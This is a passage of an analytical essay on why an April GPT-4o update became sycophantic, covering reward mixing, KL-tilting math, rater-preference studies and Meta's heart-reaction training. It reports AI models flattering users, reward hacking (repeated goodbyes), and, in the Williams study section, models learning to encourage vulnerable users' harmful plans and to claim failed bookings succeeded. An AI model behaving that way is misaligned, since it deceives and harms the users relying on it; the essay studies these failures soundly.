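Here S is each version's sycophancy score. Estimating the interaction between two changes takes four models, and covering every combination of three changes takes eight. OpenAI's phrase "among others" implies that there were more than three changes. OpenAI may have good reasons to suspect an interaction, but nothing it has published shows whether the changes interacted or their effects simply added up.

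OpenAI's list omits one possible cause, the choice of a final model based on user preference. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company narrowed its many candidates to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety, then tested these on users. One candidate, HH, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Choosing the best-liked of several models favors whatever users like, including flattery, even if no training reward uses thumbs data. The effect is limited by how much the candidates differ, and with only a handful in the final round, it was probably smaller than the effect of a reward applied throughout training. It would still have pushed in the same direction as the thumbs reward, and removing that reward would not have removed it.

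The system prompt is a poor candidate for the main cause, since OpenAI rewrote it and then replaced the model anyway.

### How much of the explanation holds up?

OpenAI said that the April update included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that it combined this with several other changes, and that it had no dedicated sycophancy test for releases. These admissions are credible because OpenAI had the records and little reason to invent embarrassing details.

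The thumbs reward probably made the model more sycophantic. The timing fits, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly mentioned user feedback when they explained the episode, and users rating answers to their own questions have an obvious motive to reward agreement. It may well have been the largest single cause, but the only direct support for that is one sentence in the Times about an internal inquiry whose methods nobody has described. Memory probably made the sycophancy worse for some users.

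Outsiders can only guess how much of the change came from a weaker primary reward signal and how much from users' preference for agreement. They also can't tell whether fresher data played any part, or whether the April update would have been tolerable without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

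## How can adding one reward signal undo the effect of another?

OpenAI suspected that the primary reward signal had weakened and that users' clicks had pushed the model toward agreement. Both effects fit the standard theory of how a reward changes a model. The theory also shows that the new reward could have had these effects without much weight.

### How a reward reshapes a model's answers

Developers want high scores from reinforcement learning, but they also want the model to stay fairly close to the one they started with, since a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the two aims as a single objective. For each prompt x, training should

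maximize: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. It is the average of log( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) ) over the answers y that the new model gives, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. The number β sets how cheap it is to move. A small β keeps the model near its starting point, while a large one lets training chase high scores, so Shapira and colleagues treat β as a measure of optimization pressure. (Rafailov and colleagues use the same letter for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse.)

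The objective has an exact solution, and the appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That is true only if r(x, y) − (1/β) log( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) ) has the same value for every answer, where r(x, y) is the answer's reward. Rearranging and removing the logarithm gives

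P_new(y | x) = P_start(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The trained model's probability of giving an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other answer grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 7.4 when β is 2. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so this idealized training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

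### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, not OpenAI's. A user is wrong about something, and the model can either agree or correct them. Before reinforcement learning, it agrees 30% of the time. The primary reward signal scores agreement 1 point below correction, and a signal based on thumbs data scores it 2 points above. The thumbs signal has weight w, and the primary signal has weight 1 − w.

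The amount by which a reward scores agreeing answers above correcting ones, when the user is wrong, is its reward tilt. The combined tilt here is

(1 − w) × (−1) + w × 2 = 3w − 1

All agreeing answers get the same score in this example, as do all correcting ones, so the formula for the new model reduces to a rule about odds:

new odds of agreement = old odds × exp(β × tilt)

The old odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose β is 2 and w is 0.2. The tilt is −0.4, and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the new odds are about 0.19 and the model agrees 16% of the time. The table gives the results for other weights. Its last column replaces the thumbs signal with one that doesn't depend on whether the model agrees, such as a reward for tidy formatting.

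| Weight on the new signal (w) | Combined tilt with thumbs | Agreement with thumbs | Agreement with a neutral signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 16% | 8% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 54% | 14% |

At w = 0.2, the model agrees about three times as often as it did with the primary signal alone, although the combined reward is still higher for correction. A developer who checked only whether honest answers scored higher would miss the change. The new model would be much more sycophantic than its predecessor because the predecessor's reward penalized agreement more.

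The example also separates the two parts of OpenAI's explanation. Going from w = 0 to w = 0.2 raises the tilt by 0.6 points, of which 0.2 comes from diluting the primary signal and 0.4 from the thumbs signal's reward for agreement. Dilution alone, as in the last column, raises agreement only to 8%. No amount of it could take the model past the 30% at which it started unless some reward also favored agreement. If OpenAI knows how often GPT-4o agreed with mistaken users before reinforcement learning, comparing that rate with the April update's would help show whether dilution could have been enough.

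### Weights on paper and weights in practice

In the example, adding the thumbs signal always dilutes the primary signal, because its weight comes from the primary signal's weight. A developer could instead keep the primary signal at full weight and add the new signal to it. With β still at 2, a thumbs signal with weight 0.2 would then raise agreement to 11%, and a neutral signal would leave agreement unchanged.

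In practice, an added reward can still weaken the others. The closest published case is Meta's experiment with Love reactions, which varied only the weight on the Love reward. In a live test, Han and colleagues found that Love reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The models' average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Safety scores also fell, by about the same amount at both weights.

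Helpfulness fell even though Han and colleagues found that the Love and helpfulness rewards were generally positively correlated, so users weren't asking for unhelpful answers. The researchers attribute the drop to a limited training budget, since optimizing more for Love leaves less for everything else. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70% to 54% in the most aggressive version. This makes OpenAI's remark about a weakened primary signal quite believable, even if nobody at the company lowered that signal's weight.

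The size of a weight can also mislead because rewards come on different scales. If the thumbs signal in the example favored agreement by 1 point instead of 2, a weight of 0.4 would produce 22% agreement instead of 39%. Developers often rescale rewards to correct for this, but rescaling can cause other problems. *CorrGRPO* (2026) examines a popular training method that generates several answers to the same prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and divides by the spread of the totals. When correlated rewards with large scales dominate that spread, they can suppress the signal from smaller rewards. OpenAI has not said which method it used for GPT-4o, so publishing the weights alone would not reveal how much influence each signal had.

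The tilting formula suggests a more precise version of Lambert's intuition that training optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move. A reward can change the model only if it gives different scores to answers that the model already produces. If GPT-4o's answers were nearly all about equally correct but varied a lot in warmth, a reward for warmth could have changed the model much more than a reward for correctness.

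### When does training increase sycophancy?

Shapira and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, prove a general version of what happens in the example. Their first theorem covers any feature g of an answer that someone can measure. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. After ideal training,

change in average g = Cov( g, exp(β r) ) / Z

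The covariance, calculated over the starting model's answers, is positive if answers with the feature tend to get larger exponential weights than answers without it. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic exactly when agreement is overrepresented among the answers that the reward favors most. For a yes-or-no feature the theorem becomes

change = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(β r) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. With w = 0.4, as in the worked example, the formula gives a rise in the rate of agreement from 30% to 39%.

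The factor p (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. With the same reward, a model that initially agreed with a false claim 1% of the time would end at only about 1.5%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely protected if it has firm knowledge of a subject, whatever the user believes. By the same reasoning, the damage should be greater on questions where the model's answers vary, such as whether a user's business plan is good.

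When the optimization pressure is weak, the exponential hardly matters and the change is approximately

change ≈ β × p (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

In practice, the second theorem means that a small amount of training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user score higher on average. For w = 0.4, it predicts a rise of 8.4 points, close to the exact figure of 9.

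When training pushes hard on a reward, average scores can be a poor guide to which behavior will increase. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the best 5% score 10. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so gentle training with β = 0.1 increases it. With stronger training at β = 1, the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the rest and agreement almost disappears. Likewise, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make agreement increase even when corrections have the higher average. A developer who tests a reward only on typical answers could miss either case.

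The third theorem covers best-of-N, a simpler way to use a reward. The model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. An answer's chance of selection depends on its rank by reward. With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 2.9 times as likely as before, and one at the median becomes half as likely. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. Unlike the formula for reinforcement learning, this result describes the procedure exactly, which makes best-of-N useful for experiments.

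### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Having taken the reward as given so far, Shapira and colleagues next ask when a reward model trained on comparisons will favor agreement. They find that this depends on the comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters perfectly, the log-odds equal the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's. This leads almost directly to their fourth theorem, that agreeing answers get the higher average reward if and only if the average log-odds are positive.

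Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 5% endorse something so appalling that they win once in 10,000 tries. Agreement wins 57% of all comparisons, but the appalling answers' odds are so low that they make the average log-odds slightly negative, so the average reward would favor correction.

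Real preferences seldom fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the paper includes an artificial case with four answers in which raters' average log-odds favor agreement but the learned reward favors correction. The fifth theorem rules this out when the average log-odds in favor of agreement exceed ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting these comparisons, and all the true and predicted probabilities are assumed to lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is about 0.22. Raters who chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time in every pair would be just over it.

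The last two theorems do not apply directly to the April update, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contain no comparisons between answers. The first three apply to a reward from any source. If OpenAI used the predicted chance of a thumbs-up as its reward, as Meta did with hearts, the tilt would be the difference in that chance between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user.

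### Do real reward models favor agreement?

To find out, Shapira and colleagues took questions from general-knowledge tests and added pressure from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

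Answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than answers that corrected it on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and tried best-of-N on a separate open model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction. This is partly expected, since the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the answers. But different models wrote the answers in the two steps, and an average gap does not necessarily predict which answer will score highest. The open model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though such training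 changes many things at once.

The figure of 30% to 40% is less well supported than the prediction about direction. The instructions for agreeing answers told the model to support the user, which may have made those answers more encouraging, and a reward model might reward that tone more than the agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also contained no real mistake, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

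A reward learned from preferences can also discourage sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether a model gave warmer feedback on poems that the user claimed to like. When they used best-of-N sampling with the public reward model Starling-RM, sycophancy fell as N grew. Yet Starling-LM, the chatbot that had gone through reinforcement learning, was still sycophantic. It was more positive about a poem 70% of the time when the user said they liked it, and more negative 93% of the time when the user said they did not. A chatbot's sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that the reward used to train it favored sycophancy.

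These results make OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o plausible but don't confirm it. The theorems assume that training reaches the ideal solution, and those that deal with raters also assume that the reward model has unlimited data. The experiments used small public reward models and mostly factual questions, whereas many of the worst screenshots from April involved personal plans and delusions. Outsiders also don't have the actual GPT-4o values to use in the formula.

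The theorems also compare a trained model with its own starting point, while ChatGPT's users were comparing the April update with the March version. In the worked example with w = 0.2, training reduces agreement from 30% to 16%, so by the standard of Shapira and colleagues there is no amplification, and the agreement penalty that they propose would be zero. Users accustomed to 5% would still notice a large change. If two versions start from the same model and train under the same pressure, the rule for comparing them is

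odds in new version = odds in old version × exp(β × change in tilt)

The April update could therefore have made GPT-4o more sycophantic even if the new mixture of rewards didn't favor agreement overall. The new mixture only had to discourage agreement less than the old one did.

### Was this over-optimization?

Lambert presents the episode as a case of over-optimization, in which training keeps improving a model's score on an imperfect reward after the model has stopped getting better at what the developer wanted. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized model earns high rewards even on new prompts, but the reward measures the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes how strong optimization can lead a model to systematically exploit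 small flaws in a reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements at OpenAI of how optimizing against a reward model can eventually make results worse. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the large one, then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which represented the real goal, rose at first and then fell. Results were generally better when the smaller reward models had more parameters or were trained on more comparisons. Penalizing the chatbot for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that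 this finding might depend on their settings.

More data justifies only slightly more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance the model may move, measured by KL. K should therefore grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify adding only about 2.3 to K. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge. By this rule, even the enormous number of clicks available to OpenAI would have justified only modest extra optimization.

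Han and colleagues saw a clear case of over-optimization at Meta, where training amplified an accidental association in the reward. People often left a heart as they said goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the largest weight on hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

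GPT-4o's flattery may have been a different kind of failure from the one in the studies by Gao and Aouad. There, the model that defined success also supplied the labels, and the smaller reward models went wrong because they learned it imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model that learns the raters' preferences perfectly, and sycophancy can still increase because the raters themselves favor agreement. Training on more clicks would only make such a reward match more closely a preference that OpenAI did not want to follow. Users who tried the April update before its release preferred it, which suggests that the reward predicted their reactions reasonably well. Lambert's label still fits if the real goal was users' lasting satisfaction.

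Optimizing less, the usual remedy, would not necessarily have helped. In the worked example with w = 0.5, halving β reduces agreement from 54% to 41%. With w = 0.2, where the combined reward still favors correction, halving β raises agreement from 16% to 22% because it also weakens the effect of the primary signal.

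## Do users reward flattery, and what do models learn from it?

The worked example used an invented figure for how much the thumbs signal favored agreement over correction: 2 points. How strongly real users prefer agreement determines whether training on their clicks was dangerous in itself or mainly diluted the primary reward signal. Outsiders don't have ChatGPT's thumbs data, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of ratings. That evidence suggests that people reward agreement only modestly on average, but much more in some conversations than in others.

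### What raters choose when they compare answers

In an early study at Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic they were and how well they matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature influenced the raters:

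P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature than answer B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if the two are equal. Each α measures how much raters favor that feature. The formula predicted the rater's choice in 71% of the pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. But no single feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise alike, the one that matched the user's views would win at most about 56 times in 100. Raters also favored truthful answers, all else being equal.

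Some of those users were right, and in those cases a rater should prefer the answer that agrees. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong, using their grader, which labels both whether a user's claim is valid and how the model responds to it. They applied it to about 42,000 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four answers. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors 92% of the time.

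| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, in points | Raters choosing inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 50% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, covers only pairs in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately. It gives the share in which the rater chose that answer, so 50% means no preference.

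Across all pairs, the gaps in inappropriate agreement are 2.3 points for HH-RLHF, 2.0 for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment. They are small because most pairs are ties. A 58% preference could still matter in training, because it corresponds to a reward tilt of about 0.3, which would nearly double the odds of agreement at the optimization pressure in the worked example. But the answers also differed in other ways, so raters may have chosen some for their detail or clarity.

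Much of the preference for agreeable answers was reasonable. When a user's factual claim was valid, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Raters in all three datasets also tended to reject answers that strongly challenged a valid claim.

The results varied much more across datasets when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favored the less agreeable answer. The Chatbot Arena figure may be imprecise, because the paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category near that minimum would have a margin of error well over 10 points. Still, many of the worst screenshots from April showed this kind of conversation.

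Higher stakes had opposite effects in two of the datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the overall gap rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Arena voters may have wanted support with their own problems, whereas HH-RLHF's paid raters had less reason to care. But the datasets also differ in subject matter and in the models that wrote the answers. Arena voters slightly favored the less agreeable answer when they had made a false claim but seemed open to correction.

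Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters like agreement and so teach models to flatter. They did not train a model on the data, though, and they note that even reasonable ratings could encourage flattery. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will often have good reason to reward agreement, and a model may learn to agree whether or not the user is right.

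### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

Existing comparisons can't show why a rater chose an answer, so some researchers have run experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum. In all four, readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant saw one answer that either affirmed the poster's actions or sided with the Reddit readers.

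In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to affirm the user's actions or to disapprove of them. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

Participants rated affirming answers as higher quality on a seven-point scale, by 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.46 points in the real ones. After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot were also about 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. A developer looking only at the ratings would have chosen this chatbot, even though its users were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

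One of the experiments also varied the tone. A warm, humanlike style did not significantly raise the quality ratings, so participants seem to have responded to being told they were right. Many described the affirming models as "objective," "fair" or "honest." If ChatGPT users react the same way, some may give flattery a thumbs-up because they believe the answer is honest.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking praise. This distinction matters for psychology but hardly for training, because a low rating for correction shifts the reward toward agreement as much as a high rating for agreement does.

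People don't always rate a chatbot lower for correcting them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little experience of machine learning used two chatbots to find errors in programs that trained simple models. The researchers kept the chatbots otherwise similar, but one endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The correcting chatbot was polite, with replies such as "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions".

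The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, but they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. With only 24 participants, Bo and colleagues could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the live chats about conflicts. It is also plausible that people mind a polite correction to their code less than criticism of how they treated a friend. A reward based on the students' ratings would have neither favored nor discouraged sycophancy, despite the harm to their work.

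Cheng and colleagues compared 11 commercial models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often on average. When Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models still affirmed that person in 51% of cases. These figures fit the idea that companies have trained models on people's approval, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible.

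### Why clicks may be worse than comparisons

Thumbs data resemble the ratings in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues in that the user judges one answer without seeing an alternative. A user who sees only a flattering answer may never learn that it missed a problem, while a user who also sees a blunt correction may find the correction useful. However, participants in the experiments all had to give a rating, while nearly all ChatGPT users ignore the thumbs buttons.

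When users choose whether to give feedback, a weak overall preference can produce a strong signal. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 95% of users don't care whether an answer flatters them and 5% love it. If everyone had to choose between a flattering answer and a plain one, they would pick the flattering one only 52.5% of the time.

Now suppose that each user sees one answer and may click thumbs-up. Indifferent users click it on 1% of answers, whether plain or flattering. Users who love flattery click it on 1% of plain answers and 21% of flattering ones. Overall, flattering answers then get a thumbs-up 2% of the time and plain answers 1% of the time, which turns a near tie into a two-to-one ratio. The difference is only one percentage point, and its effect on a model would depend on how the developer scaled the reward.

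Thumbs-down clicks may be less of a problem. OpenAI defended the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert agrees that people click it in frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A thumbs-down can still penalize a good answer. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and start a hopeless business may be frustrated because the answer was honest.

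*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users' thumbs ratings. It examined conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that relying on the assistant would disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations where the researchers found a moderate or severe risk. In a separate test on synthetic prompts, a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering response.

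This is close to what happened with GPT-4o, since the users were judging answers to their own messages. But disempowerment is broader than sycophancy, and the comparison may partly reflect the kind of conversation, because people click more in some uses of a chatbot than in others. An emotional conversation might attract thumbs-up clicks whatever the assistant wrote. *Who's in Charge?* also raises the possibility that some people have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant, in which case their clicks would accurately reflect what they want.

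### The author-coupling conjecture

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the same user who wrote the prompt. In a comment that Lambert quotes, John Schulman wrote that sycophancy probably results "when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling".

Shapira and colleagues proposed a specific mechanism for this suspected effect and called it self-agreement. Raters favor answers that match their own beliefs, so a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer an answer that endorses it, even with no wish to flatter anyone. An independent rater may not share the misconception, but a user rating the answer to their own question always does. They therefore conjecture that these "author-coupled" ratings produce more sycophantic rewards and models than independent ratings do.

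A simple example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 20% of people believe a myth, and they prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers the agreeing answer 20% of the time. If believers judge the answers to their own questions, they will choose the agreeing answer in 80% of comparisons. If raters drawn from the whole population judge the same answers, they will choose it in only 32%. Changing only who rates the answers would therefore switch the reward from favoring agreement to favoring correction.

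Self-agreement is separate from having a personal stake, since a user can believe a myth about the Great Wall of China without caring much about it. Both effects should make ratings from the user who wrote the prompt more favorable to agreement, but they call for different remedies. Using a different rater would remove the personal stake, but a rater who shared the user's false belief would still get the answer wrong.

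Independent raters sometimes prefer answers that endorse a mistake. Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions and, for each, had crowdworkers choose between an answer that endorsed it and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This could be because more of them believed the harder misconceptions and preferred answers that agreed with them. They may also have been persuaded by good writing, since the researchers used a reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

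The three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded can't settle the conjecture. In both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, raters judged responses to their own prompts, at least formally. Community Alignment shows a much smaller preference for agreement, but it wouldn't be a clean comparison even if all its raters had judged other people's prompts, because it differs in other ways. It draws on several countries, was designed to capture differences in values, and contains more conversations about morality and how people see themselves.

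The experiments on interpersonal conflicts are weak evidence against a large effect of personal stakes. Participants who discussed their own conflicts favored the affirming chatbot by 0.46 points, less than those who imagined being in someone else's. But the comparison is rough, because the imagined conflicts came with a single written answer, the real ones involved a long conversation, and the conflicts were different.

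Researchers could test this conjecture directly and fairly cheaply. They could collect questions from people who hold a false belief or have a weak plan, write one agreeing and one correcting answer to each, and have both the person who asked and a stranger choose between them. If askers chose the agreeing answer more often than strangers did, that would support the conjecture. Asking the strangers whether they shared the belief would help separate a preference for answers that match one's own views from the effect of having a personal stake. The researchers could then train one reward model on each group's choices and compare how strongly the two models favor agreement.

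### What can a model learn from a few susceptible users?

Ratings averaged over all users can hide a small group that rewards harmful answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to pick out such a group. Language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training method needs only individual answers labeled good or bad, so it suits thumbs data. After each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model again.

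The researchers designed four kinds of conversation in which users might reward bad responses. In one, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave it good ratings if it supported them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user did not see the error.

Llama began with safety training and mostly behaved well, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users' harmful plans and telling people that failed bookings had gone through. It also learned to agree with political views, however extreme. The researchers found the same general pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

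They then made the therapy conversations more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Most users were independent and rewarded sensible advice. The others were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and rewarded support for harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model did not need to be told outright that a user was gullible.

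This happens because the reward depends on user approval. A model that encourages every user loses approval from the sensible majority, and one that encourages nobody loses approval from the rest, so a model can get the highest score only by treating the two groups differently.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to prevent the problem, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

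The main weakness of this study is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior. The study shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. The researchers reply that the finding matters if even a small minority of people give such feedback, which seems fair for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The April update looked different because its flattery was obvious even to reporters, developers and people joking about cereal cafes. GPT-4o had evidently not learned to flatter only the most susceptible users. This suggests that training either rewarded agreement broadly or failed to teach the model whom to flatter. A more selective model might have led to far fewer screenshots and stayed in use longer.

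### What did Meta's model learn from real reactions?

Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions from real people, partly because hearts predicted whether new users would stay. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up clicks and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down clicks. This link suggests the clicks were informative, but people may also return to a chatbot that flatters them, as the participants who discussed their conflicts said they would.

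The reward model was good at predicting how often users would give hearts. The researchers used it to score ten earlier chatbot versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

Training on this reward increased hearts only slightly in absolute terms. At a weight of 0.3, hearts rose 28%, from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,280. The gain at 0.1 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to almost 19%. A developer can therefore change a chatbot's overall manner to please the tiny fraction of users who react, without knowing whether the others like the result.

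Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, probably because users often leave a heart when a conversation is ending. Someone who says they are having a bad day might be better off with a question than a cheerful goodbye.

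Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking, meaning behavior that exploits a flaw in the reward, only at a weight of 0.3, where the chatbot kept repeating its goodbyes. But at a weight of 0.1, 2.0% of responses already contained "bye", so most of the increase came before the researchers could see a problem by reading conversations. Treating 0.1 as a safe weight in general would be a mistake, especially for a different reaction and different competing rewards.

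Han and colleagues also found that the reward was poor at distinguishing factual answers from nonfactual ones, and that it sometimes penalized proper refusals because users rarely put hearts on them. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. OpenAI's primary reward signal seems to have counteracted sycophancy in a similar way.

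Meta's experiment gives good evidence that a small weight on users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality. It gives weaker evidence about sycophancy in the sense of agreeing with users inappropriately, because the researchers measured tone, length, helpfulness and safety, and a cheerful chatbot can still tell a user that their plan is bad. But nothing in the hearts reward would have made the chatbot do so, and the gains were largest in emotional conversations, where disagreement is often hardest to accept.

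### How much of the simple story holds up?

Raters value truth as well as agreement, and how much they favor agreement depends on the subject, who they are, and whether they are open to correction. The claim that people like flattery is therefore too broad, but experiments support it fairly well when the conversation concerns the user's own conduct. Even a modest average preference for flattery could be enough to teach models trained on people's ratings to flatter, because training can exploit that preference in every conversation.

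Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2, which used a reward model trained partly on human comparisons of responses. As training continued, the model gave feedback on users' work that was more biased toward what they wanted to hear, and became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

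By contrast, when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers less often repeated users' mistakes about poems or changed facts to suit the user. The reductions were larger when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation before the reward model scored it. The reward model could evidently distinguish more truthful answers, but by default it did not score them highly enough.

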